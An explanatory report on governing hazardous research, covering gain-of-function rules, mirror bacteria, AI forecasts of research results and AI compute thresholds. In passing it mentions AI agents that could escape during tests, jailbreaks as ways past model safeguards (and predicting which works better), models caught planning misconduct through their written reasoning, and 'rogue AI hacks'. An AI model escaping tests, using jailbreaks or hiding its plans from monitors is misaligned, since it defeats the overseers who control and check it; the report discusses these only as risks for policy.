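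The NIH told Congress that October that EcoHealth should have reported the finding immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had disclosed the data in 2018, and that counts of genetic material did not measure viral growth because they include noninfectious fragments. That is a reasonable technical point, but if EcoHealth was unsure how to measure growth, it could have asked. The NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the virus that causes COVID-19 to have become it.

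The health department's inspector general audited the grants in January 2023 and faulted both the NIH and EcoHealth. The NIH had given EcoHealth little guidance on how to comply with the condition. It did not conclude that the virus growth met the benchmark until it read the late report, and it had not followed up on that report until nearly two years after the due date. The auditors also reported that the Wuhan institute had not supplied laboratory records that the NIH requested. The precise benchmark was of little use because the only people measuring virus growth were those whose experiments would stop, and nothing happened if they didn't submit a report.

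Like any rule triggered by results, this one also took effect too late to prevent a fast-growing hybrid from being created. The delay matters less when the product stays in a freezer than when it can escape or act by itself, as a capable AI agent might during a test.

### From a list of agents to a judgment of risk

The table applies the 2012 test to four pieces of research, three of which scientists had finished before the policy existed.

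| Research | Agent on the 2012 list? | Dangerous property part of the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Mousepox virus with an added immune gene (2001) | No | No |
| Rebuilding the extinct 1918 flu virus (2005) | Yes | Yes |
| H5N1 that spreads between ferrets (2011) | Yes | Yes |
| Hybrid bat coronaviruses in Wuhan (2014–2019) | No | Partly: the team wanted to know which spikes could infect human cells |

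The test covers the two flu projects, whose plans stated the hazard. It does not cover the mousepox virus or the hybrid coronaviruses because neither agent is on the list. Adding them to the list would bring both under review, but reviewers would still have to foresee the result.

In May 2024 the Biden administration tried to close the gap with a policy that replaced the short list of pathogens with broad categories (Zimmer and Mueller 2024). The first category covered more than 80 agents and toxins, according to University of Georgia's *Dual Use Research of Concern, Pathogens with Pandemic Potential*. The second covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The final version was still narrower than one that officials had proposed the year before, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Officials also gave examples of work that would not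 normally count, which help scientists more than another definition would. Guidance at Texas Tech University lists tests of antiviral drugs on human viruses already in circulation, as long as nobody reasonably anticipates that a resistant strain would become a pandemic threat.

The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, after universities had already prepared to comply, President Trump signed an order giving officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), warned that "dangerous gain-of-function research" could cause widespread deaths and led agencies to suspend funding for such work in the meantime.

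The NIH suspended 40 projects. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the choice of projects, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public. About half of the projects involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so experts don't usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies and used no pathogen directly.

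### The policy of July 2026

The replacement took more than fourteen months. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven effects listed in 2012 almost unchanged but drops the list of agents. It bans federal funding where the earlier policies mostly required review. Its definition of a biological agent is broad enough to include microbes that spoil food or damage equipment.

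A scientist applying for federal money must now place the project in one of several groups:

- If the project seeks or achieves one of the seven effects, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one, and it could have serious consequences for society, the government won't fund it.
- If it "could potentially" produce such an effect, with the same possible consequences, a new independent body reviews it and aims to give a recommendation within 90 days.
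- Otherwise the scientist signs a statement that neither description applies, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of these statements each year.

Because the definition of an agent is broad, the phrase about consequences must exclude most ordinary microbiology. Officials cite an outbreak large enough to impair the health system as an example of such consequences, and they also count lost trade in farm goods.

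Under the policy, research has "the potential" for an outcome if experts in the field would expect that outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The 2024 policy had defined "reasonably anticipated" in nearly the same words. This is better than no definition, but it leaves unclear whether a 2% chance is enough, and the answer may depend on how bad the result would be. The policy also doesn't explain how much more likely a result must be before its risk is "substantial", although that difference determines whether a project goes to the reviewers or gets no funding.

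Under the 2012 wording, experiments that disrupted immunity or made a vaccine less effective counted only if they lacked "clinical or agricultural justification". The new list omits that condition, which could affect many projects. For example, vaccine researchers sometimes look for mutations that would let a virus escape a vaccine so that they can design a better one. Such work isn't necessarily forbidden, because a footnote allows officials to weigh its contribution to new treatments against the risk, but scientists can no longer place it outside the list's scope by citing its purpose.

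The policy turns the idea behind the Wuhan condition into a general rule. Scientists must keep evaluating their work, and if it may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Penalties may include the loss of current grants and up to five years without federal life-science funding. The rule has no threshold like the factor of ten, so each team must decide for itself when a change is large enough to report. Scientists can be penalized for failing to "recognize" an unexpected hazard as well as for failing to report one. A cautious scientist will therefore report too much or choose another subject.

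Both supporters and opponents of tighter rules have complained about the wording. Lipsitch, who has argued for stricter controls for years, thinks that in practice the policy could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told *Science* that researchers can't necessarily predict what an experiment will show, which is why they do it. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that he would rather spend money on safe facilities and training than risk banning useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). ASPR calls the policy a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance,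 and the 2025 suspensions were to continue until the guidance and the review body were in place.

The policy's authority comes mainly from federal funding. Institutions that receive federal life-science funds must report dangerous work even when others pay for it, while those that receive none are only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The gap already existed in 2022, when Boston University faced criticism for making a hybrid coronavirus. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research* reports Boston University's position that the study fell outside the rules because it had no federal funding. Officials say that covering all private research would require a new law.

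Purely computational work is also allowed, unless it involves a foreign country or organization that the government has listed as a concern. A team may use software to design a new virus, and the policy applies when the team proposes to make it. This line is easy to apply, and until recently it added little risk. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI models wrote complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked. Nobody has published an AI-designed human pathogen that works. If someone does, most of the dangerous knowledge will have come from the design step, which the policy allows.

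### Mirror bacteria

One addition to the list of banned research drew on a warning about mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. Amino acids in proteins are left-handed, and DNA is right-handed. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of the normal forms. An animal's immune system recognizes and destroys invaders with molecules shaped to fit the normal forms, so it might barely respond to a mirror bacterium. Viruses and other microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop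 it. The scientists thought building one was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells before they changed their minds.

A one-line footnote in the 2026 policy bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, on the grounds that this counts as making an agent more harmful. The classification is awkward because there is no earlier agent to make more harmful, but biologists can tell what the footnote forbids. This category was easier to define than the other banned categories, for reasons that have little to do with the drafters' skill.

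A reviewer can tell from a research plan whether an organism would be a mirror organism, because that depends on its chemistry, whereas scientists learn whether an organism is more transmissible by experiment. The same chemistry makes mirror bacteria dangerous, so a reviewer doesn't have to work out which ones would be harmful. Chan and colleagues note that mirror molecules could make good drugs because they last longer in the body and provoke less of an immune response, but a chemist can make them without building a living cell. Stopping work on mirror cells therefore does little harm to medicine at present, while stopping work on flu transmission or tuberculosis may do a good deal.

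It helped that the scientists spoke early, before any company or large research community depended on the work. Speaking early also meant speaking without certainty, because no one can test the hazard safely and the case for it rests on reasoning from how immune systems behave. Some scientists consider a ban premature for that reason. It is also less clear what to restrict among the steps that come before a living cell. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make mirror drugs cheaply, but anyone building a mirror bacterium would also need one. Scientists who agree about the bacterium still disagree about whether to restrict the ribosome, which would have to be judged, like a flu experiment, by what people might do with it next.

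## Tests of whether harm and results can be foreseen, 2019–2026

Anyone who reviews a proposal for hazards has to predict whether the method will work and whether its success would be dangerous. In the flu experiments these were nearly the same question, because a virus that spreads more easily is dangerous for that reason. In AI they are often separate questions, because a training method that works as intended can be used to train both harmless and dangerous models. Since 2019 researchers have tested both kinds of prediction, but nearly all the tests that produced numbers concern whether a method will work.

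### GPT-2 and the harms its makers feared

In February 2019 the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a small version but held back the larger ones because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email and mass-produce abusive posts. It released larger versions in May, August and November and studied the risks between releases, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains.

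CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reports that several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part that year. One of them, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release his copy in defiance of OpenAI, but changed his mind. In August two researchers from Brown University published a model as large as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing.

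When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far," though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It expected misuse to become more likely once models wrote more reliably, and that forecast was good. Defense One (2024) reported in May that OpenAI had found five influence operations using its much stronger tools, some of them based in Russia and China. By October the company had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year, according to OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024).

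The forecasters had predicted a real harm, but about five years too early and for the wrong model. They also missed some harms. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) concedes that actual misuse, such as spam for dubious medical products, often differed from what the company had feared most.

Banning GPT-2 in 2019 would have stopped a model that did little harm, but it might also have slowed the work that led to the models propagandists use now. Whether the ban would count as a false alarm depends on whether the regulator is judging one project or everything it might lead to.

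OpenAI's nine-month delay was much milder than a ban and had few drawbacks. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, still questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted." Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

### Asking researchers to foresee their own impact

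In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad. It replaced the statements with a checklist the next year. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and found large differences in how specific and certain the authors were. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected all the statements and found that authors wrote more readily about benefits than about harms.

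Neither group checked the statements against later events, but a few can now be checked. Jonathan Ho and colleagues, whose diffusion method became the basis of popular image generators, warned that such models could produce fake pictures of prominent people for political purposes. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, listed fraudulent student essays among the likely misuses, two years before ChatGPT. Both warnings came true. But Ho's team also noted that its work was similar in scope to earlier image generators, so the same warning would have suited dozens of other papers, and a reviewer could not have used it to predict that this one would matter.

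Stanford University required applicants to one of its AI funding programs to describe their project's risks to society and answer comments from a faculty panel before they could receive a grant. In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, and 58% of the researchers who answered a survey said the process had influenced the design of their project. That figure measures how much attention researchers paid to risk, but it would take years to find out whether they and the panel worried about the right risks.

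More recent work on this kind of review is mostly argument. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) object that ethics statements and impact assessments give nobody the authority to stop a harmful use. They want universities and funders to have a protected veto, and support this with a mathematical model whose numbers are assumed rather than measured. The veto would cover the transfer and deployment of research but not inquiry or publication, so even these advocates of stronger powers would wait until there was a specific use to judge.

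### Predicting which methods will work

Researchers have tested forecasts of results much more rigorously, because a result is either right or wrong and somebody has usually published it.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of rival methods from AI conference papers, removed the results, and tested whether AI systems could tell which method had done better on a set of standard tests. They trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. For comparison, 25 experts judged 45 difficult pairs, with five experts judging each pair. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, ran a similar test with a much smaller model. Both teams showed each pair in both orders and gave an AI system credit only if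 it chose the better method both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked whether a described advance would happen by a given date. They built the questions from 4,760 real advances in eight sciences, but some questions described a plausible advance that had not happened. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked for the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology.

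| Study | What people and AI systems predicted | Blind guessing | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Which of two AI methods did better, 45 difficult pairs | 50% for people, 25% for AI | 48.9% | 64.4% after training |
| Wen and colleagues | The same, 1,585 pairs | 25% | not tested | 77% after training, about 52% before |
| Mule and colleagues | The same, 869 pairs | 25% | not tested | 77.1% after training; 61.1% for GPT-5 without it |
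| Wu and colleagues | Whether an AI advance would happen, 100 events | 50% | 73.0% | 52.5% (GPT-4o) |
| Sehwag and colleagues | Outcomes of 405 experiments in natural science | varies | about 20% | 14% to 26% |

The first row is the most striking because the majority vote of five specialists did no better than chance. But the system led by only seven correct answers on 45 pairs, and the best expert on each topic, chosen after scoring, came within two answers of it. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 pairs from unpublished research, which it could not have seen in training. It got 21 right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. The small model that scored 77.1% on language-processing research fell below 50% on other AI topics. These systems have learned something about which methods tend to perform better in a familiar field, but less about unfamiliar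 ones.

Wu and colleagues' results matter more to a regulator, who usually sees a single proposal with no rival to compare it to. None of their six models scored above 52.6% when predicting whether an advance would happen, while always answering no would have scored 57%. Yet when the question listed four technical approaches and asked which one would succeed, the best model chose correctly 79.2% of the time. All six models also tended to predict dates that were too late, which is a bad bias for anyone watching for hazards. People did much better on the sample of 100, but they answered after the events had happened, and the only safeguard was an instruction to skip any they recognized.

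Those models are now several versions old. Two studies from October 2026 tested newer ones and found a modest ability to foresee results. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments. The best predictions closed about half the gap in accuracy between repeating the previous score and the best that random variation allows. Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, had models propose 415 small experiments and state the probability that each would pass a threshold set in advance. The models' Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.192, against 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments passed.

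Kanke also gave a fresh copy of each model only the original paper and the written descriptions of the experiments. It forecast the results about as well as the copy that had read the code, searched the literature and designed the experiments. That is mildly encouraging for reviewers, who also see only the written description.

### From "it will work" to "it will be dangerous"

For a project whose danger lies in its success, the chance of harm is a product:

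P(harm) = P(works) × P(harm if it works).

The experiments above improve estimates of the first factor, the chance that a method works. Suppose a predictor gives a new training method a 60% chance of working, and experts' estimates of the chance that a working version causes serious harm range from 0.1% to 10%. The overall chance of serious harm is then between 0.06% and 6%. Knowing for certain that the method works would raise both figures by less than a factor of two, while the experts' estimates differ by a factor of 100.

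It is hard to see how anyone could train a model to estimate the second factor in the same way. The predictors got their accuracy from thousands of past cases with known outcomes. Training on past cases also improved accuracy outside AI. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), the best model trained for the task assigned management research to the correct one of four quality levels 59.2% of the time, against 41.6% for a panel of senior experts and 31.1% for leading models without the training. Nobody has thousands of past AI methods labeled by the harm they caused, and people still argue about the few obvious candidates.

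When a method's success is itself harmful, predicting whether it will work also predicts harm. Some of the competing methods that Wen and colleagues compared were jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. A system that can predict which of two jailbreaks will work better can also predict which would be more useful to an attacker. This is a narrow class of research, but an agency could use such a predictor for it today.

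For other research, a mediocre predictor could help an agency decide which proposals to read first, but not which to refuse. Even if the 77% accuracy carried over to predicting hazards, the regulator in the earlier example, with ten hazardous projects among 10,000, would flag about 300 harmless projects for each hazardous one it caught.

Human experts may be more useful for judging which results are predictable. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, experts correctly predicted about 5% of the outcomes they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment, and about 80% of those they considered most predictable. They averaged only about 20% overall, so most of the experiments must have been among the less predictable ones. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of how predictable they rated the outcome. An agency could therefore first ask its reviewers whether they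 can foresee the result, and give weight to their forecast only if they say yes. For the rest, a stop rule like the growth limit in the Wuhan grant makes more sense than a guess.

Small trials can also help predict results. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that choose which of many candidate experiments an AI research agent should run. Choosing by reasoning alone raised the agent's average score on a set of research tasks from 0.684 to 0.711, and running small pilot experiments first raised it to 0.729. A regulator could likewise ask for a pilot before deciding whether to restrict a project, but if the hazard is the knowledge the project would produce, the pilot may already produce it.

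Better foresight also speeds up the research that a regulator is worried about, because a laboratory that can predict which experiments will fail can skip them. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this with eight AI research tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's results with less than half the computing, though the advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. When they put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its probability that AI progress would become self-sustaining purely through better choice of experiments rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, and their tasks were small and easy to score. Still, a public program to build better predictors for regulators would be hard to distinguish from AI capability research.

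### Three methods in hindsight

Another way to test foresight is to take methods that turned out to matter and look at what their inventors thought they were for.

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. It introduced the Transformer, a design that lets a model process all the words in a passage at once instead of one after another. The researchers presented it as a better way to translate and hoped to extend it to images, audio and video. It set records for translating English into German and French after at most three and a half days of training on eight chips. Nearly every leading language model since then, including GPT-2, has used the design. Readers could already see that working in parallel lets a model use far more chips, but the researchers valued this for saving time. Its wider importance depended on other people's later discovery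 that these models kept improving as developers made them larger. To foresee the consequences, a reviewer would have had to predict that discovery too.

On the same day, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind released a method for learning from human feedback. A person watches two short clips of a system's behavior and says which is better, and the system learns to do more of what people prefer. They tested it on video games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip from about an hour of a person's time. Part of the motivation was safety, because a machine that had learned what people want would be less likely to pursue a badly written goal. In 2020 an OpenAI team used the method to train models to write summaries. The team warned in its NeurIPS impact statement that others might use the technique to make models more persuasive or to make people dependent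 on them. In 2022 this method from safety research helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, and it did a great deal to make language models a mass product. Christiano has since argued that the work was good on balance.

Chain-of-thought prompting was developed to improve models' answers, but it also became useful for safety research. In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that a language model solved more problems if the prompt included a few worked examples with the steps written out. Their largest model's score on a set of grade-school math problems rose from 18% to 57% without further training. They mentioned that the written steps might also help people see where a model went wrong. Companies now train models to reason at length, which accounts for much of the progress since 2024, and safety researchers read that reasoning to catch models that are planning something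 they shouldn't.

These three cases were chosen with hindsight, so they can't show how often a reviewer would be wrong. They do suggest how hard it would have been to identify such work in advance. The Transformer and the human-feedback method both appeared at the 2017 NeurIPS conference, among nearly 700 accepted papers, and a reviewer who judged them by their stated purpose would have seen a translation system and a safety technique. The third method needed no training run, so a reviewer would have had almost nothing to inspect except an idea about how to write a prompt.

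### Telling safety research from capability research

Many people who want to restrict AI research would exempt work that makes AI safer, so officials would need to distinguish that work from the research they restrict. A single method, such as training with human feedback, can fall into both categories.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety measured how closely scores on the field's safety tests follow general ability. They gave many language models a range of ordinary ability tests and combined each model's scores into one number, which captured about three-quarters of the variation. Scores for truthfulness and for knowledge of ethics rose closely with that number, with correlations of around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. A company could therefore train a larger model by the usual methods and report the improvement as progress on safety.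 Scores on other safety tests fell as general ability rose. For example, larger models know more that would help someone make a weapon, so they look less safe on that measure.

The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show that any particular safety project increased capability. Its results suggest a usable rule for finished work, which is that a method counts as safety research if it improves a safety score by more than the accompanying gain in general ability would predict. Like any rule based on outcomes, this one can't be applied to a proposal because it requires results. Officials reviewing a proposal would have to rely on the applicant's description, and an applicant who wanted the exemption would describe the work as safety research.

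Safety research and other AI research also require overlapping skills. Jaffe and Sherburn treated protecting models against adversarial prompts, a standard safety problem, as ordinary AI research, and grouped it with training language models and selecting their data. A model that is good at choosing experiments could apply that skill to any of these tasks.

AI reviewers don't yet solve the problem of judging research in advance. Kanke cites an August 2026 test by Anthropic researchers in which AI judges matched experts' preferences among safety proposals little better than chance. Kanke also cites a study in which language models were strongly biased toward approval when they judged whether research proposals were sound. Some 2026 proposals avoid having to distinguish hazardous research from other research by relying on whether a laboratory will publish its work, which an official can at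 least check.

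## Compute thresholds, 2022–2026

Officials who can't judge a method from its description can still ask how much computing power it needs. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, reasoning that China would struggle to train the strongest models without them. Between 2023 and 2025 the United States, the European Union, California and New York adopted rules for models trained with more than a set number of operations.

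### Why regulators count operations

A developer can calculate training compute in advance from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip that can do about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Ten thousand of them would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^26 operations, so a developer would not do this by accident. The owner of a data center can also confirm how much computing a customer used without learning how the customer's model works.

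Training compute also tracked capability. Researchers had found that a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily as its training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Models that predict text better also tend to be better at other tasks. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that models trained with more compute scored higher on two difficult tests, though newer models beat older ones that had used the same amount.

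A high threshold also spares small projects, which can't afford that much computing. Unlike the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software, a threshold of 10^26 operations affects very few developers. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that only two publicly available models exceeded that level in April 2025, and about 30 exceeded 10^25. A regulator can examine 30 models closely, which helps with the problem of rare hazards if the dangerous models are among them.

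Heim and Koessler recommend compute as a first filter for deciding which developers must tell the government what they are doing and test their models. The test results would then be used to decide which precautions are necessary. Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute measures danger. Other measures track risk better, but they come too late to be the filter, since nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release.

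### Five rules and one veto

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to describe how it protected the model's weights and share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

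The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold.

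In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a license to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The rule did not cover weights that anyone could download, or private models trained with less computing than the largest downloadable model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. As Morrison Foerster noted, the Commerce Department deleted the entry for weights in November 2026.

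California came closest to restricting training in advance. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to adopt a safety plan and be able to shut a model down before they began any training run that would use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), eight of the state's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous.

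A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 figure but requires much less. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above that threshold. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 as amended, and Illinois has since passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

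The table shows how each rule treats research.

| Rule | Threshold | Exemption for research | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None, but the duties fell on "companies" | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 | Models made "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", and research on any model before its release | In force |
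| US control on weights (2025) | 10^26 | None for research as such, but published weights were free | Never enforced, now deleted |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | None | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 | Universities "engaging in academic research", in the bill as first passed | Takes effect in January 2027 |

These exemptions matter little to universities, which can rarely afford a run near 10^25 operations. The EU's exemption for work before release matters more to companies, which may use a strong model internally long before they sell it, or never sell it. Anthropic had three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it keeps for its own research.

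The five rules are good evidence on whether compute can identify important projects. But because none of them allowed a government to refuse permission for a training run, they provide almost no evidence on how well compute would work as grounds for stopping one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, presents the law's modest requirements as an answer to the evidence dilemma. Companies disclose what they know about the risks, officials check it, and legislators can use the evidence to write better rules later.

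### What the count leaves out

When European officials drafted their threshold, 90% to 99% of training compute went to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which trains models that these rules cover, argued that training compute was becoming a worse guide to a model's capability.

One reason is reinforcement learning, which companies now use after pretraining to teach models to reason through problems. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and Epoch AI thinks the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the computing used to pretrain GPT-4o. This comparison assumes that o1 was built from GPT-4o, an informed guess that OpenAI has not confirmed. Epoch AI judges that spending the same computing on more pretraining would have changed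 the scores very little.

Heim and Koessler had advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later stages usually used about 1% as much. The most they knew of was about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Their advice was sensible at the time, but reasoning models appeared within months. The EU and California count the later stages too, but they still weight all operations equally. An operation used for reasoning may add far more capability than one used for pretraining.

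A developer can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the training compute. The rules generally count only the small model's training, so at that ratio a model distilled from one trained with 10^26 operations would count as 3 × 10^24 operations, below every threshold in the table except the one for biological data. The bill that New York's legislature first passed tried to address this by including distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train.

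Distillation is less of a loophole for the first developer of a dangerous capability, who still has to train the teacher model. It helps later developers, some of whom may be able to distill a rival's model just by collecting its answers.

The thresholds don't count the computing used to run a finished model. A model can do things it otherwise can't when it has more time on a hard problem, or tools such as a web browser and a place to run code. A group that can't afford to train a strong model might rent one and spend heavily on a single task. Counting training operations would not identify that group, but the company that rents out the model could notice it.

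Epoch AI still thought compute was worth measuring because it is roughly fixed before training, can be audited afterward and can be compared between companies. The group also expected the developers who spent the most to keep producing the strongest capabilities.

### How a threshold ages

Better methods cause a separate problem, which would exist even if regulators counted every operation perfectly. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests on a single scale so that they could compare models from different years. Their estimate is that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that a developer can reach the same capability with a sixth of the computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years the computing needed to match a run of C operations is

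C / g^t.

With a sixfold gain each year, a run that first takes 10^26 operations would take 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, two years later. It would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about 1.3 years (log 10 / log 6). The table also gives the number of H100 chips that could do the run in 30 days, assuming each performs 10^15 operations a second at full speed. Real runs are slower and would need perhaps twice as many chips.

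| Years later | Operations for the same capability | H100s for a 30-day run | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 39,000 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 6,400 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 1,100 | No |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 180 | No |

With a threefold gain, the capability would fall below 10^25 after 2.1 years, so the more cautious estimate gives the regulator about ten more months. Companies' secrecy about their best methods helps more, because the table describes a developer who has all the latest methods, and a group that relies on published ones would need more chips.

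Even a fixed threshold will cover more models as spending on AI rises. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have crossed 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have crossed 10^26. Lowering the threshold sixfold a year to track one dangerous capability would cover many more, including models from small companies and eventually universities. Heim and Koessler say it isn't obvious whether a threshold should go up or down, because a regulator should raise it if the models above it turn out to be harmless.

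Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the frontier, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. In their median forecast, it would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. This suits a regulator concerned mainly with unprecedented capabilities. It doesn't address capabilities that were unprecedented three years ago and are now cheap, which are the more likely way for a small group to get a weapon. It also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run, which companies rarely publish.

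Effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the methods, would be a better measure. Heim and Koessler list it among the measures that track risk more closely but are much harder to obtain. To calculate it, an official would need to know the methods that a company most wants to hide.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. The disclosure appeared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), an article mainly about limits based on pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high, and that better methods had contributed most of the recent growth in capability.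 Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, wrote on X the same day that many of the models had used far less than 10^26, according to 机器之心.

SB 53 applies to Anthropic as long as the company has trained at least one model above the compute threshold. But the duty to publish a report applies to each frontier model, and the law defines a frontier model by its compute. On a plain reading, Anthropic could release a model that advances the frontier without having to publish a report on it, if the model was trained below the threshold. Anthropic publishes long safety reports anyway, but a less careful company might not.

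When the law passed, people expected the opposite problem. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, warned that more and more models might cross the threshold as computing grew cheaper. The legislature anticipated the problem better. Its findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. The state's technology department must recommend by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies, whatever the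 size of their models.

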